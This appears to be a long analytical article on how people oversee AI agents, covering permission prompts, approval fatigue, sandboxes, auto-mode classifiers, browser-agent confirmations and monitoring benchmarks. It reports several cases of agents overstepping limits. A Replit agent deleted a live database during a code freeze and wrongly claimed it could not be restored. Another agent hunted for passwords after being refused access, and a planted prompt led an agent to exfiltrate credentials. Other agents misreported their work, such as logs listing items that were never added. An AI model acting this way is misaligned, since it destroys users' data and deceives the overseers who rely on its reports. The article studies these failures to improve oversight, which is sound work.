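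The best form of oversight depends on the error. If a user wants a count of active customers and the company has three definitions of "active", every command the agent runs is harmless, so permission prompts don't help. The easiest way to prevent a mistake is for the agent to ask which definition to use. If the agent keeps retrying a test that cannot pass, a person can see this and interrupt. If it writes code that rounds prices wrongly, it probably won't ask a question or do anything that looks dangerous, but the user can still find the mistake before the code goes live. Only a permission prompt or an automatic block is likely to come in time to stop a fast, confident mistake such as Codex's deletion of home folders.

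### From approving each step to stepping in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied how people use these channels, using data from Claude Code sessions and 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Some measures come directly from the product's records, such as turn length, measured from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. For others, such as task complexity, Claude classified the material. The researchers could not read the underlying conversations for privacy reasons, so they checked the classifications against internal data where they could.

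People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

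The change may be smaller than it looks. The data on experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted agents more from the beginning. Users who approve each action can correct the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt it. The rise in interruptions therefore doesn't show that experienced users correct the agent more often overall. Anthropic adds that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks.

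The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users don't interrupt more than 90% of turns, but that still allows a fair amount of intervention over a whole session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that a typical session had about four turns, with around ten actions per turn. If interruptions were independent, a rate of 9% per turn would produce at least one in 31% of four-turn sessions, compared with 19% at the beginners' rate. It would also mean about one interruption per 110 actions, though nobody knows how many of the other actions should have been interrupted.

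Short and long turns are both hard to watch. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so if it contains ten actions, the watcher has about 4.5 seconds for each. In January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, which is longer than it took for detection to drop in most of the laboratory vigilance tests.

People seem to supervise other companies' agents less closely on hard tasks than on easy ones. Claude labeled 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

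### Why agents stop and why people interrupt

Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks clarifying questions more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. It also asks questions more often than people interrupt it, and its questions increase faster than their interruptions as tasks get harder.

To find the reasons, Claude analysed 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns and grouped similar cases together. These were the most common:

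| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
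| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | They changed the requirements | 5% |

Only 24% of the agent's stops were to clarify a request or get approval. Many of the others were ordinary collaboration, or happened because the agent could not continue without something only the user had. Users seem to interrupt the agent mainly to redirect it. Preventing damage is not among the common reasons for interrupting, although some of the corrections, or some of the 32% of interruptions made for other reasons, may have prevented it.

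Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it changes anything, may also affect how often it asks.

An agent with poor judgement could also show this increase. Suppose a simple task involves two choices that the user should make and a complex one involves ten. An agent that asks about one choice on the simple task and two on the complex one has doubled its questions, but it asks about 20% of the choices instead of 50%. To measure whether the agent stopped at the right moments, researchers would have to know when a question was needed, including cases where the agent didn't ask one.

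### Approval fatigue

People who see many permission prompts may stop reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Users approved roughly 93% of prompts, and in August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

However, a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. The same users' 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans is more informative. Plans also cover matters that people have more say in. In the study of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A permission prompt usually concerns how to do something, and it shows a command that the user didn't write.

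The best evidence comes from the test in which 1,053 paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Each tester saw one such command, which replaced an ordinary prompt partway through a coding session. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the vigilance decrement, but the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

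Fatigue during the session can't be the main explanation either, because testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have already been in the habit of clicking "approve". They also had little to lose, since they were working in a test environment instead of on their own projects. People may read more carefully when their own files are at stake, so the 13.6% catch rate is a poor estimate of how they would do then.

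Many people avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

### Sandboxes and automatic approval

One remedy is to ask less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox in which Claude Code can change files in the current project folder and contact approved servers without asking. The sandbox removed 84% of permission prompts in use inside the company. At that rate, a user would reach the fiftieth prompt after about six times as much work as before, and each remaining prompt would concern an action outside the sandbox's limits.

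The sandbox also works when nobody notices anything wrong. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's defences by persuading an employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included instructions, among routine steps, to read a file of cloud passwords and send its contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. It had little reason to ask, because the instructions came from its user, and the user trusted the text. A sandbox that blocked the password file or the outside address would have stopped the theft. But a sandbox does not prevent a bad deletion inside the project folder, where the agent is allowed to work freely.

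Another remedy is to let auto mode's classifier decide instead of the user. The agent can read files and edit those in the project without the classifier's approval. For most other actions, the classifier receives what the user wrote and what the agent is about to do, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the agent's earlier commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision.

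In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Like the agent with the old branches, the classifier has to infer how much a vague request permits, which asking the user would settle.

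In the test with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while the testers blocked 143 (14%). The classifier had missed only six of those 143, so requiring both to approve every command would have raised the total to just 943, or 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it let through. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

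These commands were planted and chosen to be clearly dangerous, which may be why the classifier missed only 11% of them, compared with 17% in Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems.

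Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, and it has an interest in showing that its product works. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent tests. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

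### How 17 developers oversee their agents

Records of clicks can't show what people were looking at or why they trusted the result. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, most of them experienced programmers and all of them regular users of coding agents. The three researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the developers. They found four kinds of oversight:

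| Kind of oversight | When | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Before giving the agent a task | Writing standing instructions, listing things it must never delete |
| Co-planning | Before the agent starts work | Drafting a plan together, splitting the task into small parts |
| Real-time monitoring | While it works | Reading its log, pausing or stopping it |
| Post hoc review | After it finishes | Reading the changed code, running tests |

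The developers talked most about reviewing finished work and rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers gave the agent small tasks that it finished quickly. When developers did step in, they relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting the agent midway often failed, and one developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

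This complicates Anthropic's view that experienced users supervise by active monitoring. A user can interrupt 9% of turns without watching the rest, for example by looking up when the agent seems slow, which was the second most common reason for interrupting. The interviews cover few people and predate the sessions that Anthropic studied, so habits may have changed. Still, both sets of evidence are consistent with users watching little, and most fast errors would then go unnoticed until they had done damage.

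Reviewing code after the agent has written it works well because bad code usually does no harm until somebody runs or releases it. But the developers also took shortcuts when reviewing. Many treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was right. A test that the agent wrote can contain the same misunderstanding as its code, so wrong code can pass it. The developers also skimmed summaries, and they tended to trust the agent in unfamiliar programming languages because they couldn't judge its work.

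Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than people can read. Co-planning may be the most useful response, since it lets the person correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. Co-planning can't settle questions that come up only during the work, so the agent has to ask those as they arise.

### Do agents ask when instructions are incomplete?

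*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether asking questions helps coding agents, using 500 real software problems. A language model shortened each problem description, removing important details. Agents then worked from the full description, from the short one alone, or from the short one with a chance to question a simulated user who knew the rest. When the agents were required to ask, every model solved more problems than from the short description alone, with gains of up to 74%. The best, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full description.

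The models were much worse at deciding whether to ask. In another test, each agent received either a full or a shortened description, along with a neutral or strong instruction about asking questions. The neutral instruction said that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and the strong one said that questions were critical to success. "Missed" is the share of shortened descriptions where the agent didn't ask, and "needless" is the share of full ones where it did.

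| Model | Missed, neutral | Needless, neutral | Missed, strong | Needless, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

For Sonnet 3.5 and Llama, stronger encouragement to ask questions mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. Only Sonnet 4 improved on both. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it solved fully described problems about as well as Sonnet 4, so being good at solving problems doesn't guarantee that a model will ask questions well.

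These models are now old, and the test was easy in one respect, because the gaps were there from the start. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, published in April 2026 by researchers at Scale AI, agents discover most gaps only as they work. The benchmark has 300 tasks in programming and database queries, each with three to five gaps that the agent can't fill by guessing. For example, a query might ask for "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick". On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 11% of the gaps when it saw only the task description, and 61% when it also had access to the database.

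The benchmark scores both kinds of mistake. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a real gap. The combined score is

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five gaps but needs 50 questions to do it has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so it scores only 14.5%. The results for database queries show how much depended on asking. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

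| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

The best model passed only about one in ten programming tasks when it had to ask for missing information. Pass rates were low partly because the agent had to fill every gap to pass. An agent that independently finds each gap 61% of the time will find all four in a task only 14% of the time. Agents can often complete real tasks without filling every gap, so the benchmark exaggerates how often a missed question ruins the result.

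The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing and worked confidently from wrong beliefs. Claude more often noticed but didn't act on it. In 45% of the cases where Claude failed to follow the user's intent, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted an answer. A product could catch some of these failures by checking the agent's reasoning for signs of doubt and sending the user a question when it finds them, though this wouldn't help when the agent has no doubts.

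Training can improve the questions agents ask. The researchers rewarded a smaller model for each question that addressed a real gap and penalised it for irrelevant ones. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database queries also helped with programming. Newer models seem to have improved as well. Scale Labs' HiL-Bench leaderboard lists 79.67 for Muse Wonder 1.0 and 65.32 for GPT 6 Astra. In April, no model exceeded 62% on recall, precision, Ask-F1 or tasks passed when it had to ask, so the new scores are probably progress whichever of these measures the leaderboard uses.

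Researchers have also tried to improve the questions without retraining the model. In Edwards and Schuster's Ask or Assume method (2026), the model decides whether to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that this approach often misses necessary questions. CONTRA instead searches widely for possible questions and filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions per task, it had a better combined score than Ask or Assume with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code with the same model.

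Agents may ask for missing information too late or not at all. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, the first question came on average 43% of the way through the work for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the decisions not to ask may have been justified, since an agent can sometimes succeed without the missing information. But an agent that waits until halfway through a task to ask may already have built on a wrong guess or taken a step that it can't undo.

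An agent that hits an obstacle also has to decide when to stop trying. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) separates two errors in coding agents: continuing despite enough evidence that they can't succeed, and giving up on a problem they could have solved. Continuing can be dangerous as well as wasteful. In another example from Anthropic's log, an agent that was refused access partway through a task started searching the computer for other passwords instead of asking.

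### The Replit database

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database without asking. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had been building an application with the agent for over a week, and he described the events in public posts. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a database command that erased records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Dhanorkar and colleagues list the deletion among irreversible errors, but Lemkin recovered the data by restoring an earlier version, which the agent had told him was impossible.

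When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had seen empty results from the database and had "panicked". A language model's account of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of what caused it. But if the results really were empty, there was a visible sign of trouble before the deletion, and the agent should have asked before acting. Lemkin had already told it to ask, but the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, which the software didn't enforce.

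As with the deleted home folders, a person watching the screen would have had little chance to stop the command. They could have stopped the agent earlier, when they saw the empty results, if they had guessed what it would do next.

The best opportunity to intervene came days before the loss, when Lemkin had already complained that the agent invented data and ignored his instructions. A dedicated supervisor could have removed the agent's access to the live database then, without having to react quickly. Having a person watching also helped afterwards, because Lemkin noticed the loss and tried the restore even though the agent had said it wouldn't work.

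A permission prompt would have held the command until Lemkin answered. He had just forbidden all changes, so he had good reason to refuse, but if he had already answered dozens of prompts that day, he might have approved it without reading it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, the same command would have destroyed only test data, even if the agent hadn't asked permission and nobody had been watching. Masad also promised a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss.

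## Confirmations, live supervision and records in browser agents

Lemkin got his database back because Replit could restore an earlier version. An agent that works in a web browser acts on shops, email services and other sites that its user doesn't control, and often there is no earlier version to restore. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025 for errands such as ordering groceries, sent help requests before important steps. It also used continuous monitoring on some sites, where it worked only while the user stayed on the page.

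### What made Operator stop

Operator used websites by viewing screenshots, clicking and typing. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI tried the model on 100 requests of the kind it expected from users. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 mistakes, eight of which a user could reverse within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious: the model emailed the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and got an item wrong in a food order.

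OpenAI added four safeguards that involved the user. The takeover for logins and payment details comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*.

| Safeguard | Trigger | What the user had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The agent was about to complete a purchase, send an email or do something else with outside effects | Approve or refuse |
| Takeover | A site needed a password or payment details | Type them in, while the agent took no screenshots |
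| Watch mode | The agent was on a sensitive site, such as an email service | Stay active on the page, or the agent paused |
| Refusal | The task was too risky, such as a bank transfer | Do it without the agent |

Confirmations had something in common with both permission prompts and clarifying questions. OpenAI decided which types of action needed one, but the model had to recognise each case and stop by itself. It could therefore fail to ask, so OpenAI measured its recall, here the share of necessary confirmations that it requested. The first test used 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI (2025) repeated it in May for a version of Operator built on the o3 model, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives results for the product that replaced Operator in July:

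| Product | Recall at launch | Recall in the July card | Financial transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with GPT-4o | 92% | 90.8% | – |
| Operator with o3 | 94% | 92.1% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 91.0% | 100% |

The July figures for the two Operators are lower than the original ones, perhaps because the test had changed. OpenAI considers 91% an underestimate because many apparent misses were errors in the evaluation. Overall recall was similar across the three products, but the misses seem to have been in less serious actions. ChatGPT agent also asked for confirmation before sending 99.9% of high-stakes messages. The cards don't report how often the agents asked for confirmation needlessly, which recall doesn't penalise.

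OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. Because the confirmations have a recall of 92%, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they were asked about to achieve that reduction. This seems optimistic, given how approval fatigue affects users of coding agents. If users caught half of those mistakes, the reduction would be 46%.

Watch mode could cover some of the cases in which the model failed to request confirmation. In ChatGPT agent, it came on when the agent was logged in to an email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. Operator stopped if its user left the page, unlike Uber's car in Tempe, which kept driving while the person monitoring it looked at a phone. But a user can be active on a page without reading it, much as a driver's brief glance at the road reset the timer in Ford's hands-free cars. Even an attentive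 user who saw a wrong address had to intervene before the agent's next click.

Operator also had an automatic monitor for prompt injection, an attack in which a web page or email contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. An agent that mistakes such instructions for legitimate ones has no reason to ask for help. The monitor detected 76 of 77 attacks from OpenAI's tests and paused Operator on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300.

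Pausing is a good fallback for most errands when the user doesn't answer a request for feedback, but ChatGPT agent could in some cases go ahead anyway, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. That may be reasonable for a question of taste, such as which of two restaurants to list first. Checking out a shopping cart still required the user's input.

### Confirmations in ChatGPT Work

OpenAI has since retired both products. The old help page, *ChatGPT agent*, now directs users to ChatGPT Work, which has its own cloud browser. The agent should still ask for confirmation before any action that would be hard to undo or would create a financial, legal or similar commitment. OpenAI tells users to check the website, recipient, item, date and price before they confirm. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* also describes a secure form for logins.

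The new browser also asks for permission to use each website. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, users can relax this setting, but consequential actions still need a separate confirmation. In the reviewer's test, the browser sometimes asked the reviewer to take over manually when the reviewer couldn't, in some cases because the interface had frozen. Help requests like these are useful only if the person who receives them also has working controls.

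It is unclear whether watch mode still exists after the change. OpenAI now advises users to follow the agent's progress in the conversation, whereas watch mode enforced supervision by pausing the agent when the user left.

In November, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a stricter rule for purchases, with a payment system that requires a security check each time an agent buys something. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the check is a Face ID scan. The safeguard no longer depends on the model recognising that it is about to make a purchase. The scan confirms who approved the purchase, but that person may not have read the order.

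### What Magentic-UI's users missed

Like the developers who mostly reviewed finished code, many users of browser agents would rather leave the agent running and check the result later, using the record of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research browser agent from Microsoft. Its users can edit the plan before work starts and take over the browser at any time, and they must approve irreversible actions. The record contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

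In the first study, people ran three tasks at the same time. They had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of 12 aquarium calculations.

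In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them went on to get the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart when only two had been, and the participant believed the log.

The aquarium task also shows that asking the user a question, or having the user watch, may achieve little. The agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, which affected the price. Only two of the 12 people noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both then wanted the resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them.

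Participants liked the agent's clarifying questions and wanted more of them, preferably grouped into one interruption. When the agent stopped for approval, some wanted to suggest an alternative instead of just accepting or refusing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think that asking about every small choice would burden users too much, even though small choices can change the answer.

### Three summaries of the same kind of record

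People found the full record long and repetitive, so the second study tested three ways to summarise it. The 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the answers from finished tasks were correct. They could still consult the full record.

| Summary | Contents | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
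| Citation | A written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The specification did best but took longest. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct answer.

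People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". An agent can follow a good plan and still misread a page, and a flowchart of the plan does not show that error. Listing the assumptions helped some people find errors because it showed choices the agent had made without asking.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

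For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full record, so that clicking a requirement brought up the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference the researchers don't consider meaningful. The published averages also make it possible to work out the underlying counts:

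| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more errors with the new interface than with the ordinary record. The small gain came from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the ordinary record. People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner with the new interface, but with so few participants, the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The rise in confidence among people who accepted wrong answers is better supported, though its interval only just excludes zero.

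Green check marks may have caused some of that confidence. If the agent's record wrongly described a requirement as met, the interface showed it as met. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's record, and generating them automatically could add more mistakes.

People may also catch fewer errors in daily use than the 13 of 24 caught in the study. The participants knew they were supposed to look for mistakes, and half the answers contained one. If an agent is wrong once in 50 tasks, its user has less reason to spend four minutes on each check, and people tend to overlook rare targets anyway. Several participants said they wouldn't put in this much effort in everyday life.

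### When a later review is early enough

In review after the action, a person checks finished work without having watched it and without waiting for a help request. The agent doesn't have to notice its own error, and the person doesn't have to react within seconds, but the reviewer has to find the error while somebody can still undo the damage. Of Operator's 13 test mistakes, a later review could have dealt with the eight that were easy to reverse. It could also have corrected the medication reminder if the user had checked the calendar before the dose was due, but it couldn't have unsent the email.

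In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent at 10:00 to buy three things, then goes into a meeting until 12:30. The agent gets all three purchases wrong. The user needs six minutes to read the record, spot the mistakes and try to cancel, so nothing can be corrected before 12:36.

| Mistake | Last chance to cancel for free | Result at 12:36 |
|---|---|---|
| Ink cartridge for the wrong printer | 16:00, when the shop sends it | No loss |
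| Wrong dish for lunch | 11:30, when the kitchen starts cooking | $20 lost |
| Non-refundable concert ticket for the wrong night | 10:00, on payment | $90 lost |

A break in the meeting at 11:00 would have saved the lunch but not the ticket, which only a check before payment could have saved. The cartridge is the easiest mistake to correct, because the user will find out that it doesn't fit even without reading the record, and can then return it for $8 in postage. If the agent had bought the right cartridge for $15 too much, the user might never find out.

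These differences affect whether a confirmation is worth the interruption. Suppose an agent gets four purchases in 100 wrong, and reading each confirmation properly takes 20 seconds, or 33 minutes for all 100. If the purchases are cartridges, the four mistakes cost $32 in postage, so the user may prefer to skip the confirmations and return the wrong items. If they are tickets, the mistakes cost $360, and a user who caught only half of them would save $180. ChatGPT Wallet requires a check in both cases. This rule is simple and hard to bypass, but frequent checks on cartridges could teach people to approve tickets without reading.

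### Monitors that search the record

If people miss nearly half the errors in a record, another model might point out what to check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test this. The monitoring model has to find consequential choices that an agent never put to its user, and cite the evidence. The benchmark covers only software work, where the records are longer than those of most errands. It has three parts with 100 examples each:

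- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from a task description. The monitor has to find choices in the code that the remaining description doesn't settle.
- In SilentSwap, they changed five behaviours in a program so that it no longer matched its description but still passed its existing tests. The monitor has to find the changes.
- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only what came before the objection and has to pick out the decision.

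Eight models were tested with and without a tool that sorts the evidence into related groups of actions. The tool helped in most comparisons, but the best score for identifying the disputed decision in real sessions was 0.52 out of 1, with half marks for a partial match. The best score for finding missing requirements was 0.56. The tests were easier than real oversight in that the monitors had advance information that every session contained a decision to find and every altered program had five changes. The tests were also harder in some respects, because six of the models ran with reasoning switched off and the other two with it set to low.

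Sun and colleagues also tested whether three of the monitors could tell when there was nothing to report. For real sessions, they used 50 that contained a decision the user should have known about and 50 that didn't. The table gives the share in which the monitor raised an alert:

| Monitor | Alert needed, plain record | Alert needed, with tool | No alert needed, plain record | No alert needed, with tool |
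|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 94% | 88% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 58% | 40% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 54% | 36% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna seldom missed a case because it raised an alert almost every time. GLM-5.3 was more selective but missed nearly half of the cases. If one session in ten contained such a decision, GLM-5.3 with the tool would raise about 20 alerts per 100 sessions, and five would be real. A user could probably tolerate that many alerts, but would still have to find the other five decisions without help.

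More detailed records would not fix most of these failures. In the real sessions, three monitors using the tool each failed on 55 to 59 of the 100 examples, and in each failure the text they had received contained the relevant evidence. They didn't recognise its importance, much like the people who had the full record and accepted a wrong answer. With the plain record, the same three models did worse on longer sessions, citing at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest sessions and 42% of the longest.

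A monitor can also run before the agent hands over its work, when mistakes are easier to correct. Sun and colleagues connected their tool to Codex and ran five research tasks once with it and once without it. In one task, Codex had to choose the best settings for a classifier, but the plan didn't specify whether accuracy or recall mattered more. Without the tool, Codex chose accuracy and mentioned the assumption only in its final report. With it, Codex asked first, and the user also chose accuracy, so asking didn't change the result.

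In another task, Codex added training data and reported an improvement of 3.3 percentage points, but some of the new examples were altered copies of the data used to measure performance. With the tool, Codex traced where the examples came from, told the user about the problem and kept the original version.

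## Which errors each design catches in time

Oversight failed at different points in the eight cases. In some, nobody noticed the error, in others a person noticed or replied too late, and in Austin a person replied in time but was wrong.

| Case | Who had to notice | Time available | What got through | What the fallback did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance experiments | The observer | Brief, down to a third of a second in the foggy simulator | 15–30% of signals at first, 25–50% later | There was none |
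| Safety driver in Tempe | The operator | 2 to 4 seconds for an attentive driver | A pedestrian the software never recognised as one | Held back braking, then slowed gently |
| Takeover requests | The car | Ten seconds or more, but less for sudden hazards | Hazards the car doesn't recognise | Stops the car with its hazard lights on |
| School bus in Austin | The car, then the remote agent | No limit, since the car had stopped | Flashing lights and extended stop arms | Waited safely until the wrong answer came |
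| Blackout in San Francisco | The car | Almost none once a car blocked traffic | Mostly late replies rather than errors | Waited in the road, blocking emergency vehicles |
| Robots that ask | The robot or a watcher | No limit, since a stuck ring can wait | 21 of 227 attempts failed when robots called, 1 of 228 when a person watched | Waited without doing harm |
| Coding agents | The agent, the user or a fixed rule | From an instant to several days | Deleted home folders, and 86% of planted dangerous commands | Waited for approval, if a prompt appeared |
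| Browser agents | The agent before an action, the user afterwards | Until payment or sending, or hours if reversible | About 9% of necessary confirmations, and 11 of 24 wrong answers in a later review | Paused |

In this table, each design catches some errors in time but not others. Knowing what kind of error to expect is more useful for choosing between the designs than knowing whether the system is a car or a coding agent.

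### Doubts the system recognises

A help request works best when the system can detect its own uncertainty and can wait without doing harm. The ring-threading robots met both conditions, and volunteers supervising three of them got more done by answering ThriftyDAgger's help requests than by watching all three. Someone monitoring continuously can also help when a robot is uncertain, but has to keep watching while nothing is wrong.

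In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) treats human attention as the scarce resource in supervising agents. Close supervision may be feasible for one agent but not for hundreds, so somebody has to decide which agents and actions to check. Help requests leave much of that decision to the agents. If each request takes two minutes and each agent sends three an hour, one person can handle requests from at most ten agents, and fewer if the requests can't wait. The same person could probably watch only one or two agents properly.

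But an agent can register a doubt and still carry on, as Claude sometimes did in the HiL-Bench tests. Foster notes that an agent may have to reason about both the task and whether to involve a person, and a model such as Qwen 3 Coder can be good at the task but never ask for help.

### Errors the system doesn't flag

When an agent doesn't flag an error, someone or something else has to notice it. Overseers can't rely on an agent to request a review it has a reason to avoid.

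A person who continuously watched one robot caught nearly every failure, including those the robot would not have asked for help with. Uber also relied on continuous monitoring in Tempe, but its operator was looking at a phone. The robot was still learning and often needed help, so the person watching it had a reason to pay attention that Uber's operator lacked.

Even an attentive watcher has to check the right thing. Zhu and Cai recommend comparing the actual result with the user's goal instead of asking the model whether it succeeded. Looking in the shopping cart would have revealed the failed pizza order. This helps less when a wrong result looks right. If code rounds prices wrongly, a person has to test it or read it closely to find the mistake.

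### Harm faster than any reply

Neither design helps once a person has too little time to react. This was the case with the child in Santa Monica and the deleted home folders, and it would be the case if a car recognised a lorry only 60 metres away. Someone monitoring the agent can help in such cases only by acting on earlier signs, as Lemkin could have done when the Replit agent began to invent data.

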